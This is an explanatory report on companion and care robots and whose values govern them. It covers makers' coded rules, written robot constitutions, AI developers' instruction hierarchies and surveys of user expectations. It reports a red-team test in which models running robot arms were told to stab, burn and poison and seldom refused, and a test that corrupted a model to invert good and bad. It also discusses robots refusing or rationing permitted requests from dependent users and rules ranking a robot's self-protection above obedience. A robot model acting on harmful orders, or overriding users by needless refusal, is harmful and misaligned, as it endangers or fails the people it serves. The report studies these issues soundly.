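# Whose ethics does a home robot follow? The user's values and the moral code programmed into companion robots

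## Companion robots and the people whose values they carry

Companion robots are machines that people buy or borrow for company at home, and many also give reminders, monitor someone's health or help with the housework. Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic in poor health, can no longer fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, but she tells her care robot to bring her a drink.

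Emma is a fictional character invented by the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, for a poll whose results appeared in Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015). Her case raises the three questions that make up this subject. What did the robot's maker build into it that bears on a request like hers? What does Emma expect of a machine meant to help her? Should the robot work out the right thing to do at all, or only follow a choice that a person made earlier?

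A robot's programmed moral code is everything its maker put into it that determines what it does when values conflict, whether or not anyone wrote it down as ethics. A value is something people think is worth protecting, such as health, privacy or the freedom to run one's own life. If the engineers never thought about alcohol and the robot fetches whatever the user asks for, its code on alcohol is to obey. *What Should We Want From a Robot Ethic?* (Asaro, 2006) starts from a similar problem, in which two people give a robot conflicting orders. The robot might obey its owner, the more powerful person, or whoever makes the more ethical request. People often face such dilemmas and settle them in their own way, but because a robot is built, a designer has to choose how it will settle them. Asaro adds that a designer who lets the robot learn its rules is still responsible for how well the learning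 works.

### Kinds of robot, and the people around them

A service robot does useful work for people outside factories, and the most common one in homes is the robot vacuum cleaner. A social robot is a machine with a physical body, built to interact with people through speech, gesture or other social cues, so chatbots and on-screen characters don't count. A companion robot is a social robot sold or lent to keep someone company, often with reminders, monitoring or household help. "Care robot" is a looser term. The Austrian Federal Chancellery's *Robots Care Older People* explains that it covers machines that do chores, machines that help people eat, bathe or get out of bed, and companion robots meant mainly for people with dementia.

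The maker of a companion robot designs it and usually runs the software behind it. The owner is the person or organization that bought it, the user is the person it serves, and a bystander is anyone else its actions affect. With most household appliances the owner is also the user, but with a care robot they may be different people. The Open Roboethics initiative's *Should ownership influence decision making of a care robot?* describes a hospital that sends a patient home with a robot to monitor their health, or a relative who buys one to look after them. If Emma's daughter bought the robot, the daughter is the owner, Emma is the user, and a grandson who visits on Sundays is a bystander. Ownership ordinarily determines who may give a machine orders, but the owner of a care robot may have bought it precisely so that it would not do everything the user asks.

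### What is on sale or in trial in late 2026

ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (May 2026) notes that, apart from robot vacuums, the closest thing many older adults have to a caregiving robot is a speaker with a voice assistant. ElliQ, a tabletop machine that swivels, builds on the voice assistant to serve as a companion for older people.

South Korea has gone further with Hyodol, a soft doll that looks and talks like a seven-year-old grandchild. It reminds its user to take medicine and lets guardians follow the user's movements from a distance. About 10,000 of the dolls are in the homes of older people who live alone, many through local governments, so it is already common there for one party to supply the robot and another to live with it. Monash University's *Home helper robots* also lists LG's Q9 and Samsung's Ballie, two Korean robots that the companies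 are developing to work with smart-home systems.

Robot pets go back decades, and the newest is still a prototype. Colin Angle, the former head of the company behind the Roomba vacuum, unveiled the furry Familiar in May 2026, and sales are expected to start in 2027 (Banino, 2026, *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*). Its maker says it will learn the routines and moods of the people it lives with. When someone has been sitting disengaged for a long time, it will come over and invite them to get up or step outside. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company, stresses that the robot has no screen and that the company does not profit from the time people spend with it. Plenty of people would welcome the nudge, but it reflects a judgement about how someone should spend an evening, which the company made before the robot entered anyone's house.

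Brenda and Brian Marquis are trying out a Stretch 4, a wheeled robot from a University of New Hampshire laboratory, in their flat in Durham, New Hampshire, ABC News reports. Brian, 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash. Brenda, who uses a motorized wheelchair, looks after him. The robot rolls out of the hallway several times a day. It asks Brian whether he wants to exercise and, if he says yes, plays a workout video on its screen. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water. Momotaz Begum, who runs the laboratory, wants to lighten the caregiver's work and thinks tabletop companions cannot do enough of it.

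Humanoids get the most attention but have done the least in ordinary homes. The best-known one meant for private buyers is NEO, which wears a soft knitted suit and is made by the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. 1X has begun full production at a factory in Hayward, California, and planned to deliver the first robots to private customers by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. Mielnik reported in July that NEO would not work fully autonomously at first and that human operators would control it. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, admired its touch-sensitive hands but found that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. In November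 Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, described a NEO head without a body that could sit on the mantelpiece and control the house. ABC News also warns that a humanoid might trip and fall on somebody who cannot get out of the way.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

For Emma's case, it is more useful to distinguish these products by how ethics enters into what they do than by their capabilities, which vary widely. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor set out the classification that most later writers use.

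An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose operation helps or harms people, whether intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. A basic robot vacuum is also one, because someone may trip over it.

An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design but does not reason about them. Moor's example is a cash machine, which checks that the money is there before paying out. NEO's body is an example in the home. The Next Web's *OpenAI-backed 1X opens California factory targeting 10,000 home humanoid robots* describes it as light, soft to the touch and free of places that could pinch a finger, and those features protect people whatever the software is doing.

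An *explicit ethical agent* represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose its actions. In Moor's account, it can handle many kinds of situation and work out a reasonable answer when principles conflict. Emma's robot would be one if it weighed her health against her right to decide for herself, took account of what she had already drunk that day, and reached different answers on different evenings. Moor also counts Isaac Asimov's fictional robots as explicit agents, because they consult three laws before they act. He points out that a household robot following the first law, which forbids it to let a human come to harm, would be tiresome. It would keep interfering with people's plans, since most involve some risk.

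A *full ethical agent* also makes ethical judgements, but it has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about something). In the household example, Emma and her daughter are full ethical agents. Moor did not expect such robots in the foreseeable future, if ever, and thought robot ethics could do without them.

A machine can belong to more than one of these kinds, and its behaviour on a given day may not reveal which. Two robots might both decline to bring Emma her whisky, one because its maker has blocked every request for alcohol, the other because it has weighed her wishes against her doctor's advice. They look the same until Emma asks for wine to put in a stew, or a beer for her son-in-law. The first robot refuses again, while the second could at least distinguish these requests from the earlier one. Moor describes an explicit agent as acting from ethics and not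 merely according to it.

He wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents rather than settle for implicit ones, though other writers dispute this. His most useful remark for a home robot is that a robot might be perfectly competent to decide what a person should have for her next meal, but she would probably still prefer, with good reason, to decide for herself. Being good at ethical judgement does not give a machine the right to make the decision. Emma could accept that her robot is better at judging what the drink would do to her liver and still want to have it.

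Asaro instead describes a continuum from machines with no morality to fully autonomous moral agents, with children as the familiar example of something in between. He argues that once people start building an ethical system into a robot, they have to say whose system it is and whose interests it serves. Moor's classification leaves that open, since a robot could be an explicit ethical agent whether it carried Emma's values, her daughter's, her doctor's or the manufacturer's.

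### Three questions that people confuse

"Robot ethics" can mean at least three things, which Asaro distinguishes. The first is how people should build and use robots, such as whether Emma's daughter may buy a machine to police her mother's drinking, or whether a company may sell it for that purpose. The second is how the robot should behave when Emma asks. The third is how people should treat robots, such as whether Emma does anything wrong if she kicks it.

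Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, use the same division to define their field. Computer ethics has traditionally dealt with how people use machines, whereas machine ethics is concerned with making machines behave acceptably towards their users. Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017), in *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, likewise separate the problem of how AI systems should behave from that of how people should treat them. They cite a set of British robotics principles under which robots have no moral standing, though they think later machines may make the question of treatment harder.

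Whose ethics a home robot follows is a question about design, use and behaviour. How people should treat robots is a separate subject, outside the scope of this report, and whether the robot has rights doesn't affect the case of Emma's drink. Design and behaviour are hard to separate, since for any robot now on sale a person decided how it would behave or how it would learn to. Asaro warns that if people credit robots with moral agency too early, they may use the robots to escape responsibility for what they do through them.

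### Why the home is a special case

Asaro uses the self-driving car as a contrast. It is technically sophisticated but, in his view, morally simple. Legislators presumably wrote traffic laws so that they do not conflict, and a car that obeys them and works as designed should hurt nobody. This may understate the moral difficulty of driving, but households have no published code for who may have a second glass of wine or which bedroom doors stay shut. Families make up such rules, seldom write them down, and disagree about them.

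The people in a home are also unequal. The Great Bend Tribune's *Will your family robot share your family's values?* asks what a robot should do if a child tells it to pour a hot drink on a younger sibling. The robot should refuse, though that is not easy to engineer. Cases involving adults are harder to answer, because the person who buys the robot and sets it up is often not the person who spends the day with it. Burton and colleagues raise the related problem of how a robot's responsibility for caring for people fits with wider responsibilities to society.

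A robot's refusal has greater consequences for a user who depends on it. Someone who can walk to the cupboard can still get a drink if the robot declines to bring one, but Emma cannot walk there, so she goes without. A user who relies on a robot for food, medicine or company also cannot easily switch it off in protest, and a user with dementia may not be able to say afterwards what the robot did.

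All this happens in the home, people's most private space, and the maker remains involved there after the sale. The Robot Report explains that NEO's owners can schedule a 1X employee to guide the robot remotely through a chore it cannot yet do, and that its abilities should grow with each software update. The company promises zones that the robot will never enter and a way to blur the faces of people it meets. These protections are sensible, but they are part of software that 1X writes and can change.

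Moxie, a small robot that coached children of about five to ten in empathy and self-control, depended on servers run by its maker, Embodied. Embodied wound down in late 2024, and according to The Gadgeteer, the servers shut down on 30 January 2025 and every unit stopped talking. A successor company reopened orders in February 2026 and ran a new official service until 30 June. In the meantime, outside programmers had written a free replacement that got the robots talking again but left out the child-safety filters, so a family that switched to it kept the same robot with a different moral code.

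## How a maker's values get into a home robot

Families who moved their Moxie to the volunteers' software replaced its conversation rules but kept the body that Embodied had designed. Any robot's moral code is spread across several such layers. Different people set them at different times, and some of these people work for companies other than the one selling the robot. The table shows, from the hardware outwards, how the layers usually work in a consumer product.

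| Layer | Who decides | Can the user see it? | Can the user change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body and sensors | The robot's maker | Mostly, from the robot and its specifications | No |
| Fixed safety limits | The maker's engineers | Only when the robot stops | No |
| Scripts, blocked topics, permissions | The maker, and the account holder within the maker's menu | The settings, yes; blocked topics often only by running into them | Only the account holder, and only what is on the menu |
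| Training of the AI model | The model's developer, often another company | No | No |
| Written instructions to the model | The robot's maker, under the developer's rules | Rarely | Only where the maker passes on the user's preferences |
| Updates, remote operators, end of service | The maker, or whoever takes over its servers | Through notices, sometimes afterwards | Rarely |

### The body and its fixed limits

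A robot's body and sensors determine which conflicts can arise. ElliQ, a tabletop companion, has no arms to bring Emma her whisky, so its makers never had to decide whether it should. A robot without a camera cannot film Emma in her dressing gown, but it may not notice that she has fallen either. Buyers can judge the hardware before they pay, which is hardly true of the other layers.

A maker can also set limits that hold regardless of what the rest of the software does. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of robots that the AI laboratory Google DeepMind sent around office buildings to practise handling objects. Whatever anyone told it, each robot paused when the force on its joints passed a threshold and could be stopped with a physical button.

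A stop that depends on an AI model detecting something is weaker. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes a similar stop in an earlier model, but warns that the feature is still research and not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

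Stopping can also be the wrong thing to do. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, note that a robot that abandons a task while holding a full container still has to put it down somewhere. They also imagine a robot moving a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm keeps a safe distance from the pitcher, as its rule requires, but the cord pulls the pitcher off the table. Whoever writes a limit decides which harms it covers, and the robot will enforce the limit even where it doesn't address the danger. Tsai and colleagues want a safety mechanism that the rest of the robot's software cannot bypass, which would also mean that the user cannot lift its limits.

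### What the design standards ask of makers

ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, deals with this physical side. According to Tsai and colleagues, it covers hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property, when people use the robot as intended or in ways the maker could reasonably foresee. A robot could presumably meet the standard and still bring Emma ten whiskies in a row, as long as it did not injure her while delivering them.

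BS 8611, a British guide published in 2016 and revised in 2023, advises designers to look for ethical hazards as they would for physical ones, such as sharp edges, and to reduce the risk from each. These hazards include deceiving users and making them too dependent on the robot.

Under IEEE 7000, a standard the engineers' association IEEE published in 2021, a design team identifies the values of the people a product affects, ranks those values by priority and turns them into technical requirements, recording the value behind each one. A companion standard, IEEE 7001, grades how transparent a system is to different groups. The scale for users starts with something like a manual, and a higher level requires a machine that can explain what it has just done.

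A maker could comply fully with IEEE 7000 whether it put Emma's independence or the health of her liver first. The standard requires a company to write down how it ranks values but lets the company choose the ranking. All of these standards are also voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them.

### Menus, permissions and blocked requests

Owners encounter the maker's values most directly in the robot's settings, which include its scripted lines, the subjects it will not discuss and the account permissions that determine what each user may ask for.

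*Good Things Come in Trees* (Tuttösí, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out permissions for a home robot that fetches things. The design had not yet been tested, but it shows how many small judgements such permissions require. The robot sorts people into household members, friends, relatives and strangers, and then by age. It gives nothing to children under five. A request for a dangerous object, such as a knife, starts a 30-minute cool-down period, and a request for a mind-altering one starts a four-hour period, during which the robot will not hand over anything in the "vehicle" category, presumably including car keys. If the robot refuses a dangerous or mind-altering object, the cool-down period restarts. The robot also estimates the user's mood and withholds such objects from almost everyone who seems extremely angry.

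The administrator of the account chooses who counts as a member of the household and initially decides who may mark belongings as personal. The designers set the age bands and the four-hour wait. Tuttösí and colleagues acknowledge that the user wants a robot that is safe, trustworthy and useful, while the developer wants rules that are easy to build and the company wants something it can reproduce in many settings. A fixed four-hour wait is easy to build and reproduce, but it may not suit a particular user.

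They also advise erring on the side of caution, because the average user can fetch the object herself. Emma can't, and neither can many people with impaired mobility, whom the same paper lists among those a robot could help. A default that would only make most users take a short walk would determine whether Emma gets the object at all.

### What training leaves in the model

The planner is the part of a robot that decides what to do next. In newer robots it is often a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text. The robot's maker may get this model from another company. Any developer can build on Gemini Robotics ER 2, the model that halts for people nearby, which Google released on 30 July 2026. Hansen and Xu explain that it talks with people, plans the steps of a task and leaves the movements to a separate model that controls the motors.

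Such a planner has inclinations that its developer trained into it, deliberately or not, before the robot's maker writes any instructions. Nobody can identify these by inspecting the finished model, so researchers have to find them by testing. They can be hard to override. When Han, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Robot Values*, told planners to favour a value that went against their usual preference, the planners chose the wrong action 80% of the time on average.

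A test that the group Robocurve published in September suggests that a home robot's maker should not count on training to make the model refuse obviously harmful orders. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that three AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, controlled real two-armed robots while researchers repeatedly told them to carry out five hazardous tasks. The models explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from a single model refusing a single task. These figures do not measure harm done, because a robot that does not refuse may still fail at the task.

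### Robot constitutions

A robot's maker may be unable to retrain the model, but it can give the model written instructions. A robot constitution is a list of rules in ordinary language that the planner receives along with each request. In 2009 roboticists said that they could not build Isaac Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws "are in English", but language models have since removed that obstacle.

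The AutoRT paper, published in January 2024, describes using a constitution, or set of written rules, to choose tasks for a fleet of robots in offices. Over seven months in four buildings, the robots made about 77,000 task attempts, with more than 20 robots running at once. One AI model described the view from a robot's camera. A language model read the description together with the constitution and proposed tasks. In a second pass, a language model assigned each proposal to a human operator or an automatic program, or rejected it and cited the rule it broke. Its instructions included the worked example "peel the banana", rejected because the robot had only one arm.

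Ahn and colleagues adapted their opening rules from Asimov. They cut the clause that forbids a robot to let someone come to harm through inaction, the part of the first law that Moor thought would make a household robot tiresome. They also moved obedience from second place to third, below the robot's duty to protect itself, because people were likely to ask for things that would damage the robots. The rules are reasonable for a laboratory that owns its robots, but a maker that copied them would bring the laboratory's priorities into the home. In Emma's flat, the order of the rules could let a robot refuse to cross a wet floor to reach her, to protect its motors. Another rule barred any task involving people, animals or other living things, which would rule out most of what a care robot is for.

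The constitution made a large difference in a deliberately difficult test involving people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. With no rules and no filter, 18% of the proposed tasks were safe and feasible. The share rose to 57% with the constitution only at the filtering step, 70% with it only at the proposing step, and 83% with it at both. In a sample of ordinary scenes, 31 of 259 proposals were unsuitable. The filter caught 17, and human operators rejected the other 14, but an ordinary household has no trained operator to do this. Ahn and colleagues conclude that prompting a model with rules does not guarantee that it will follow them, and that robots working this way still need some human supervision.

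#### Rules written by machines

Ahn and colleagues wrote their rules by hand, but Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had AI models write them. The process begins with an ordinary picture of a home or office, taken by a camera on a robot or a person's head. A model suggests an addition that would make the scene risky, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator adds it to the picture. The model then invents situations for the picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and writes rules to prevent the bad ones. A picture with a chainsaw on a table led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

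This yields far more rules than a constitution can hold. One way to reduce them is to go down the list and keep a rule only if it adds something new and does not conflict with those already kept. A model can then amend the remaining rules by generating a case in which following a rule would go wrong, rewriting the rule to cover that case, and repeating the process. For example, Asimov's first law, read literally, forbids a robot surgeon to cut a patient open, so the amended law requires the robot to minimize harm.

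To test a constitution, Sermanet and colleagues gave a model a situation and an instruction and asked whether the instruction violated the rules. They then checked the answer against the verdicts of people who had judged whether the same instruction was undesirable. Of the 339 constitutions they compared, the best agreed with people 84.3% of the time, but that figure averages two very different conditions:

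| Condition | Best constitution | No constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 87.7% | 83.6% |
| Model told to treat good as bad and bad as good | 80.9% | 33.6% |

The rules therefore add about four percentage points to a model that already behaves well, and much more to one that someone has corrupted. Even the four points are uncertain, because the model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question. The winning text has 128 rules and nearly 300,000 characters, about as long as a short novel, so users are unlikely to read it before switching the robot on. A two-line constitution based on the idea of a good person did slightly better in ordinary use, at 88.8%, but fell to 61.3% when the researchers reversed the model's sense of good and bad.

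All these scores measure agreement with the raters, who do not live in the house. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In a live trial, the model rejected cutting a banana because it misidentified the banana as fragile. It also rejected cutting an egg because its rules forbade harm to living things. The researchers did not call the egg decision a failure because people disagree about using animals for food. They do not recommend a universal constitution. They value written rules partly because people can inspect and change them, and they want people to do so for their own setting. Emma gets that benefit only if the maker shows her the rules and lets her edit them.

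#### The successors in 2026

Researchers still give planners constitutions of this kind. The planner in *Refusals That Bend* (2026) has 63 rules, and several repeat, word for word, rules that Sermanet and colleagues' models generated. One of these, which a model derived from doctored pictures, is that the robot should report safety hazards or security breaches to the appropriate authorities. In Emma's flat, someone would have to decide whether her drinking is a safety hazard and which authorities are appropriate.

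Google DeepMind's work has since concentrated on the limits of particular robot bodies. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models written limits, such as a maximum lift of 20 kg, and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could safely handle. The models of September 2025 broke the limits in 38.6% to 75% of the tests. The researchers then trained models to reason about such limits before answering, and these did better than all the leading models they had tested. How well a robot keeps to its maker's written instructions therefore depends on how the developer trained the model that reads them.

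The 2026 models come with a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, recognizes impossible tasks and asks for human help when unsure (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest model in the family on 10 November and again named safety among the improvements. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, objects that passing ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify a whole robot or settle what a particular robot may do in a particular place. Even a planner that does very well on all of these tests could take orders from the wrong person.

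### How AI developers rank themselves, the product company and the user

The robot maker's instructions are subject to the rules of the company that developed the model. Google DeepMind (2026) states in its documentation for Gemini Robotics ER 2 that the planner complies with Google's general safety policies about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash does. Those policies prohibit certain kinds of harmful on-screen content, so they hardly apply to a request to fetch a bottle from a cupboard.

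OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that rank whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's Model Spec puts the company's own rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds a product, then the user's. Text that the model finds in a document or picture has no authority by default. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (January 2026 version) sets out a similar but less rigid ranking. Claude should treat the business somewhat like a trusted employer and the user like a trusted adult member of the public. The business may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against their basic interests. Whatever the business says, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look for help elsewhere.

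Suppose a company builds a talking companion on such a model and instructs it never to discuss alcohol. Emma asks it how to cut down on drinking. She cannot lift the ban, because the company's instructions take priority over hers, but under Anthropic's rules the device should at least tell her that it can't help with this. Under both documents, her daughter, who paid for the robot, is just another user unless the company turns the daughter's account settings into instructions of its own.

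The product company therefore has to decide for itself whose instructions take priority in the home. Tsai and colleagues argue that the words of an owner, a guest and a product label should not carry equal weight, and that a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) does not settle who may override a rule. Model suppliers leave much of this to their customers. Google DeepMind tells people who apply to try its robot models that it has not tested the models on every make of robot, and that they are responsible for using them safely.

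### Updates, remote operators and shutdowns

The maker can still change most of its original decisions after selling the robot. When a 1X employee remotely steers a NEO humanoid through a chore, the robot's conduct depends partly on that stranger's judgement and on 1X's instructions.

A new model can also change a robot's conduct even when its written rules stay the same. Google released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026 and version 2.5 in November. Hansen and Xu report that the July planner follows safety instructions better than its predecessor did. If a maker replaced the older planner with the July one, the robot could treat the same rule differently, and its user would have no obvious way to find out why.

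The maker can also end the service. Jibo, a talking tabletop robot that recognized faces and danced, went on sale in 2017 for about $900. Its company failed the following year and sold its assets. In early 2019, Jibo told its owners that its servers would soon be turned off and thanked them for having it around. A division of the Japanese telecoms group NTT later bought the technology and directed it towards health care and education. In December 2024, Embodied told Moxie's owners that it was closing and that their robots would stop working. In both cases, the companion people had bought depended on its maker's finances, which they could not influence or judge from the robot itself.

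A robot that ran its AI model on board would be less exposed. One of the models that Parada announced in July turns instructions into movement and runs on the robot without an internet connection. But in the tests by Jindal and colleagues, the smaller, faster models suited to running on a device were generally worse at judging danger than the large ones. In 2025, at least, a maker that wanted its robot to keep working after the company closed would have had to accept a planner less able to judge what might hurt someone.

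## What people expect a home robot to do

A robot's maker could ask the public how it should treat someone like Emma, as researchers have been doing for more than a decade. People agree fairly well about a few things a robot should always or never do, but their answers on a case like hers depend on who owns the robot and how the researcher asks the question.

### Who bought the robot

The Open Roboethics initiative's 2015 poll presented Emma's case alongside that of Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old. Jack lost the use of his right side after a stroke, so he relies on a care robot for his meals. His doctor has told him to eat healthily to lower the risk of another stroke, but he orders the robot to bring him junk food. The poll drew 325 responses, according to Robohub. In both cases, more than three quarters of respondents said that a robot owned by the patient should obey at least some of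 the time. Fewer than half said so when someone else owned the robot.

Almost half of the people who wanted a patient's own robot always to obey wanted somebody else's robot never to obey. Those who answered "never" for the patient's own robot also answered "never" for somebody else's. The shares who chose "sometimes" and "often" were about the same for both robots.

The initiative then asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on its owner, with a family member, a hospital and an insurance company as examples. Respondents split evenly. This conflicts with the earlier answers less than it seems to, because the totals could look much like this if half the respondents changed their answers according to who owned the robot and the other half ignored ownership. But Robohub does not report how each person answered both questions, so some people may well have changed their minds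 about Emma because of the owner and then said that ownership should not matter.

Respondents may reasonably have cared less about who paid for the robot than about why it was there, for instance to keep Emma off alcohol. They may have reconsidered when asked the general question, with an insurance company among the possible owners. A maker that looked only at the answers about Emma and Jack might let the account holder make the final decision, although half the respondents rejected ownership as a basis for it.

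Many respondents wanted something the poll's scale from "never" to "always" could not record. One proposed a robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys. Another wanted the patient and the doctor to go through the programming together. Others were firmer, saying either that people may do what they like with their own property or that the patient's health comes first. The respondents were volunteers, and Robohub does not report their ages, their countries or whether any of them needed care, so the percentages are a poor guide to public opinion.

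### Tact, emergencies and allergies in two countries

Most conflicts at home are smaller than Emma's. Li, Milani and colleagues, in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (2019), gave 15 illustrated scenarios to 301 people in the United States and 435 in China, whom they paid through online survey platforms. Each scenario set two or three norms against one another, from a list of ten:

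- protecting people from danger
- considering their feelings
- protecting their privacy
- securing sensitive information
- finishing the task efficiently
- obeying social rules
- following the owner's commands
- accommodating what people are doing
- telling the truth
- serving the owner's interests

Participants rated each possible action separately from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), so a person could approve of two incompatible actions. The researchers also varied the details at random, so some participants read about a dinner guest with a slight allergy and others about one with a severe allergy. The paper reports six of the 15 scenarios, and the table gives mean ratings from four of them.

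| Situation | What the robot might do | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone asks its opinion of an outfit | Answer honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 |
| | Answer tactfully | 3.94 | 5.14 |
| Fire or burst pipe while the owner is in the bathroom | Go straight in | 5.35 | 4.56 |
| | Knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 |
| A guest may be allergic to a dish | Interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 |
| | Do nothing, out of politeness | 1.66 | 4.21 |
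| Payment details are missing from a grocery order | Ask the owner | 5.97 | 5.35 |
| | Look them up in past purchases | 3.72 | 4.47 |

Participants in the two countries often agreed on the best action. In both, they preferred the robot to tell only the owner about the allergy, to ask for payment details, and to step aside for a person walking on the wrong side of a hallway. When the robot had witnessed an accident that may have been its owner's fault, participants with both countries combined preferred it to give evidence only if the owner told it to (5.40). Always telling the truth scored 4.71, and speaking up only when the evidence helped the owner scored 3.95.

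American and Chinese participants ranked the options in opposite orders for both the outfit and the bathroom. Americans leaned towards honesty and a robot that rushes in, while Chinese participants leaned towards tact and a robot that knocks. The gap for the bathroom is small, however. Chinese participants preferred knocking by less than a quarter of a point, and nationality accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how people rated going straight in. A robot that followed "the Chinese preference" would therefore do what the residents didn't want in many Chinese homes. People were also more willing to have the robot barge in for a fire than for a burst pipe. With outfits, Chinese participants wanted tact for the owner and the owner's friends but honesty for strangers, while the relationship made no significant difference to Americans.

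The widest gap is over whether to stay silent about the allergy, where nationality accounts for 39% of the variation. Li and colleagues suggest this is because food allergies are less common in Asian countries and people there take them less seriously. If so, the participants disagreed about how much danger the guest was in rather than whether safety matters more than good manners, and a robot with sound medical information might not have to choose between two cultures.

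Some of what looks like a national difference may come from age or sex. The Chinese participants were almost ten years younger on average than the Americans, and nearly two thirds of them were women, compared with half of the Americans.

### What older people say about falls, fishing and gambling

The average age in both of those samples was well below that of most people who need a care robot. ACCOMPANY, a project to develop a robot companion that helps older people stay in their own homes, went to the likely users. Draper, Sorell and colleagues, in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* (2014), report on nine focus groups with 55 older people in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The groups discussed four invented householders:

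- Marie is reluctant to do the walking that would help her recover.
- Frank resists going online, though his daughter thinks a fishing forum would give him company.
- Nina is rude to her carers and her robot.
- Louis wants nobody alerted when he falls, and he gambles on the internet.

Participants usually started from the householder's right to decide. One French participant said, "if they say no it should be no". But they assumed that the householder was of sound mind and had agreed to have the robot. Some said that because Marie had accepted the robot's help, she ought to walk when it prompted her. Draper and colleagues have some sympathy for this view, but add that under ordinary healthcare ethics she could still refuse, and the provider might then reasonably take back the robot, along with any features she had come to like. The argument is harder to apply to Emma. The poll's version of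 her story says that a robot "is stationed at her house", but doesn't suggest that she agreed to one that would ration her drink.

Many participants thought that respecting Frank's autonomy still allowed some pressure, such as adding the forum to his robot and letting him come across it. One suggested pretending to press the wrong button so that he would see it. Participants accepted that Louis might want to try to get up by himself, but not that he should be able to program the robot never to call for help. They did not agree on when it should call. Many thought his gambling was his own business, while others would have limited it.

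The Dutch groups were more willing than the others to have the robot encourage Nina to be polite, whereas a British participant found it infantilizing for a machine to insist on "please" before handing over a cup of tea.

Participants also repeatedly looked for ways to resolve the conflict. One proposed that if Marie wanted to watch something on television, she could tell the robot that they would walk in an hour and a half. Participants also expected the older person to negotiate control over the programming with family and carers, much as respondents who favoured compromise in the Open Roboethics poll had suggested for patient and doctor. Groups this small can show which reasons people give, but not how common each view is.

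Many of the older participants doubted that a robot could be company, and a larger survey found similar doubts. In June 2020, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues surveyed 1,082 adults with an average age of 64 for *Comfort and Data Sharing With Artificial Companion Robots Among an Online Cohort* (2021). Of the respondents, 68.7% did not think a companion robot would make them feel less lonely, and only 15.0% were at least somewhat comfortable with one recording their conversations.

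Some people also want to discuss certain subjects only with humans. In *Understanding the Connection Among Ikigai, Well-Being, and Home Robot Acceptance* (2023), Americans in assisted living liked the idea of talking to a robot but did not want its feedback on diet and lifestyle, because they thought a person was better for that. Someone with this view might accept a robot that would not bring her whisky but object if it talked to her about what drinking does to her health.

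### How much agreement a rule needs

A maker also needs to know whether enough people agree to justify writing a rule. In another invented case, a patient called Annie refuses her prescribed medicine. In a study published in 2020, researchers asked 223 Americans to judge 12 things a care robot might then do, from asking her again to physically restraining her. Six of the actions intruded on her privacy and six on her autonomy. The researchers also varied which of eight non-fatal illnesses, including acute schizophrenia, she would suffer without the medicine, to see how much the stakes changed people's answers.

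More than 75% of participants agreed on about half of the combinations of action and illness. They accepted that the robot should repeat its request, and they rejected restraint for every illness. For the three most severe conditions, they also accepted that it could record the refusal and tell a doctor or someone Annie trusted. They were divided over small intrusions on her privacy when the illness was mild, and over limits on her freedom when it was severe. A maker could safely use these answers to program rules for the gentlest and harshest actions, but would still not know how hard the robot may press a seriously ill patient who keeps refusing.

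The researchers expected people to agree more about a real robot in a particular setting, because they would have less to imagine. That is plausible, though a clearer picture of the robot might also sharpen some disagreements. The participants' median age was 34, and few worked in health care. Many actual patients may reject a rule even where three quarters of participants agree on it.

### Blame for standing by

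Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, tested how people in Japan and the United States judge a robot that does nothing, which a cautious maker might think is the safe choice whenever people disagree. Their case was far more drastic than any in the home. A runaway train in a coal mine will kill four miners unless someone stops it by opening a chute, which would drop another miner to his death. In some versions a repairman decides, and in others a repair robot does. Participants first judged whether opening the chute was morally permissible. They then learned what the man or the robot had done and marked on a slider how much blame he or it deserved.

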